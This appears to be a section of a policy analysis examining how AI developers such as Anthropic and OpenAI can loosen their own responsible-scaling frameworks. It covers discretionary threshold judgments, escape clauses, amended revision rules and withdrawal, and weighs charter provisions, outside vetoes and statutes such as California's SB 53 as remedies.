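Outside approval, notice periods and public logs apply when a developer amends its framework, so a developer can avoid them by getting the same result without an amendment. It might judge that its model has not reached the threshold, or use an escape clause, which lets it depart from a threshold in stated circumstances. It might also change the revision rule before changing the threshold, or withdraw the framework.

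### Judgment at the point of measurement

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied one threshold to a test score. If a model succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks, the company would treat it as showing early signs of autonomous replication and apply ASL-3 safeguards. For biological weapons, Anthropic was still developing its tests with outside experts.

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks, or could be stricter than the thresholds they represented. It also replaced some numbers in its testing method, including a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, with informal estimates. Anthropic said nobody could yet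 predict the right buffer with confidence.

That reason is sound, but the numbers had made it easier to tell when Anthropic fell short. The company's review of its first year found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Under the new wording, the same tests would probably have complied.

One critic objected that whether safeguards were needed now depended on the personal judgment of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer. A chief executive has strong reasons to want a model released. Another reader replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the two leaders would only review a case their staff had already made. The critic accepted both corrections but still thought the old triggers were more objective, because they depended on test results. Even those triggers left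 some discretion, because Anthropic could, as the critic noted, decide afterwards that a test had been too conservative.

The affirmative case put the burden of proof on the company, so doubt counted in favour of safeguards, an advantage this criticism leaves out. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because of such doubt.

Anthropic's current policy no longer requires the company to assume that a model has reached the automated-research threshold when it is unsure. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and it treats the automated-research threshold as met if it "determine[s]" that one of the conditions holds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and normally tell the board and the Trust afterwards. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to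 interpret the policy.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, then decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A stricter rule would treat any model that passed the preset score as having crossed the capability threshold, unless the developer published its reasons for deciding otherwise. The developer could replace an outdated test before running it on a new model, but not after seeing the result.

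### Escape clauses

Escape clauses have been part of the frameworks from the start. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. It suggested that in some scenarios a developer could keep scaling up its models if the risks from other developers doing so were unacceptably high.

METR attached demanding conditions to the clause. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that applied to everyone, including itself.

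Anthropic's first policy, published a week before METR's proposal, had a narrower exception. According to GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help in the defence. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, noted that the policy mentioned communicating with governments only in this case.

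Anthropic also ruled out counting other developers' language models as part of the baseline when measuring how much risk a model added. Its stated aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each developer points to the others' dangerous models to justify its own.

Version 2.0 made the exception much broader. According to GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The exception no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or catastrophe to be imminent. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

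OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened.

| Provision | When the developer may do less | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 proposal | Other developers' scaling creates unacceptable risk | Try everything else first, and admit that its own scaling is unsafe |
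| Anthropic, version 1.0 | An extreme emergency | AI must help in the defence, in the example given |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public admission, and safeguards that stay stronger than the rival's |
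| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Whenever neither of its two commitments to delay applies | Extra analysis and approvals if the case for going ahead relies on rivals' risk |

As GovAI explains, Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did not match it. Under the current provisions, Anthropic starts from a lower level and promises more only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead.

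This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Without strong evidence about rivals, OpenAI is not allowed to relax its safeguards, but Anthropic does not have to delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments apply and will have to use its best judgment.

A third commitment in the same appendix can only strengthen Anthropic's safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it need not delay a model in the meantime. Karnofsky describes the competitor commitments as a signal of intentions and expects both their benefits and drawbacks to be small. He did not want the company to promise a costly pause based on facts about rivals that it could rarely check.

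OpenAI could get round its clause through another part of its framework. OpenAI lists the baseline risk from other companies' models among the factors for the Safety Advisory Group to consider when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without formally invoking the clause or making the public admission it requires. The clause also sets no date for restoring the usual safeguards.

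*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a different reason for scepticism. Its author doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than a rival, but prefers a promise to say so publicly and share evidence to no promise. The clause might also make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

An escape clause has a clear advantage over an amendment because it leaves the threshold in the text, so outsiders can see that the company has departed from it and ask when it will return. But this works only if using the clause is easier than amending the policy. Anthropic never had to declare that its exception applied, because it rewrote the policy first. The company says the situation it fears, pausing while careless rivals continue, has not yet arisen.

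Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed its escape clause. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. Openly rewriting the policy well before any emergency avoids teaching them that. It also avoids the moment METR wanted, when a company would have to tell the authorities that its own models were no longer safe.

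Anthropic has kept part of METR's idea. In its Risk Reports, the company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even if rivals make its contribution look small. If Anthropic relies partly on the risk from rivals to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

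### Amending the revision rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy contained a revision rule. The company thought that safety levels written far in advance "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", so it set deadlines for writing them instead. It would define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3, define those for ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model, and so on. It would then always have limits in place for its next model.

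On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic replaced this promise with a duty to reconsider its thresholds after each safeguard upgrade. Fifty-two days later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time.

The change was only partly an escape from the old promise. Version 2.1 also added one threshold and split another in two, so Anthropic did some of the work the promise was meant to secure. It kept its broader pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had also given up prespecified tests five months earlier, so it would have struggled to say what defining the next level's tests still meant.

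But the old promise was stronger in that it required Anthropic to finish the tests for the next level before training could continue. The replacement only requires a review, which Anthropic can complete without writing anything new. Version 3.0 then made it unclear what counts as an upgrade. In less than a year, two amendments turned a firm deadline into a duty that may never apply, and the company followed its amendment procedure both times. The version 2.1 entry on its policy page mentions the new promise but not the old one, though the changelog inside the policy covers both.

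OpenAI had a weaker version of the same idea. In April 2025, it wrote that it would halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity before any such update appeared. OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra in separate posts, so it may have kept its promise to specify them. It broke no commitment by not updating the framework first, because it had only said that it expected to.

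These cases show a problem that affects every revision rule a developer writes for itself. Suppose a framework requires an outside body's consent before the company loosens a threshold, but the board can amend the framework alone. The board can delete the consent requirement and then loosen the threshold. The company could add a second rule to protect the first, but the board could delete that one first. However many rules the company adds, nothing protects the last one, so a rule its author can repeal binds the author only as far as repeal is difficult or damaging.

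Under the current text of Anthropic's policy, the board can amend the rule for changing the policy by the same procedure as any other part. Anthropic has already changed its revision rules, giving the Trust more power over outside reviews but relaxing the deadline for publishing a new version.

### Withdrawing the framework

A developer could also abandon a framework it finds too restrictive. Karnofsky expects companies that adopted one mainly to look good to keep their commitments while these have little effect, then drop them once they clearly start to matter. He thinks this will damage the credibility of safety work in general, which was one of his reasons for wanting more realistic commitments.

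A company can withdraw part of its framework without announcing it, simply by no longer following it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2023 framework promised that independent third parties would audit its risk scorecards, but the company ignored this promise. The 2025 version instead provides for outside testing when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. The commentary calls this provision weaker but more honest.

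California's SB 53 now limits outright withdrawal of a framework, because it requires large developers to publish one. But the law does not stop a company from having two. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it uses separate compliance frameworks to address legal requirements that differ from the policy. It could in principle withdraw the voluntary policy and still have a framework that meets the state's requirement. OpenAI also has two frameworks and could do the same.

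A company can also keep strict requirements in its policy but stop promising to follow them. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic changed the stricter safeguards for future models from commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI notes that the change left it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes on its own.

### What could stop the regress

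A company that repeals its revision rule damages its reputation, which discourages repeal even without a further rule. The reaction to version 3.0 shows this, since GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments and complained that the company had let its promise to pause appear more binding than it was. Anthropic may find it harder to get credit for its next promise.

The company went ahead anyway, so the damage to its reputation was not enough to prevent the change. A developer known for caution also has much more to lose by weakening its framework than one without that reputation, so the pressure is weakest on the companies that most need it. And people can punish a broken promise only if they understood what the company had promised, which was in dispute here because the escape clause was in a footnote.

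A provision in the company's charter, its founding legal document, would be harder to repeal, because boards usually cannot amend a charter without the shareholders' agreement. That alone would not help much, since shareholders may profit when a threshold loosens. The charter would need to give the outside body a veto over both loosening the threshold and changing the provision itself. The regress would then stop, because the company could not abolish the veto without the body's consent. The safeguard would still depend on the body's independence, since a company that could replace the body's members could install people who would approve the changes it wanted.

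Anthropic's Trust could hold such a veto. For now the board only has to consult it, so the regress ends with the board.

A statute can stop the regress more firmly because the developer doesn't write it. The American one-way rule for appliance standards binds the Department of Energy because only Congress can repeal it.

SB 53 does this only in part. The state can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but the developer doesn't need permission to change that framework, so it can weaken the text and then comply with the weaker version.

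Anthropic's security standard shows how this could work. If SB 53 had applied in May 2025 and covered that standard, Anthropic could have been fined for releasing Claude Opus 4 without meeting the old text. Amending the text eight days before the release, as the company did, would have removed that risk. The law would then have given the company 30 days to justify the change, until 13 June, which was 22 days after the release.

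Penalties for breach can encourage weaker frameworks, because they give a developer a legal reason to delete commitments it expects to miss and to keep new ones vague. If a company has a separate framework for legal compliance and the state enforces only that one, the company can put its ambitious promises in the other. The maximum fine of $1 million is also unlikely to deter a company that would lose months of sales from a leading model by complying.

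A legislature could close the main gap by holding each model to the framework in force when its training began. A developer could still loosen a threshold, but only for later models. Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the security standard that applied at the start of its training. But a mistaken threshold would still bind any model already in training, so the law would need an exception for corrections that an outside body approved.

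The people who proposed these frameworks did not expect them to solve the problem alone. METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and were no substitute for regulation. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* likewise argues that if the risk is large, regulation is more realistic than relying on voluntary action by companies.

### Making escape costly enough

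Defenders of revision rules can reply that no commitment is absolute. Legislatures can repeal laws and countries can amend constitutions, yet laws and constitutions still restrain people. On this view, a revision rule only has to make escaping it difficult and visible.

The earlier worked example partly supports this reply. Letting a developer repeal its ceiling at a cost has the same effect as charging it for an exception. With a bias of 0.2 and the best ceiling, 0.8, the developer never gains more than 0.16 from repeal. If repeal costs it that much, the ceiling always holds and society's expected loss is 0.029. If repeal costs only 0.04, the developer repeals the ceiling whenever the best threshold for society is above 0.8. Society's expected loss rises to 0.035, so the ceiling keeps half its advantage over free revision even at this lower cost.

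However, the penalty has to grow with the developer's bias. If the bias doubles to 0.4, the penalty must quadruple to 0.64 for the best ceiling always to hold. If the penalty stayed at 0.16, society would do better with a fixed value that nobody could repeal. When a rival is about to release a similar model, the developer's bias is likely to grow. The reputational penalty is likely to shrink at the same time, because the developer can point out that the rival has no such rule.

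Some of the four routes are also easier to see than others. People can compare an amended framework with the old text, and withdrawing a framework is hard to hide, but a generous judgment about a test result may leave no public trace. If a rule makes amendments difficult but leaves measurement to the developer, a developer under pressure has more reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold. A rule that requires outside approval of amendments therefore also needs to give outsiders access to the test results.
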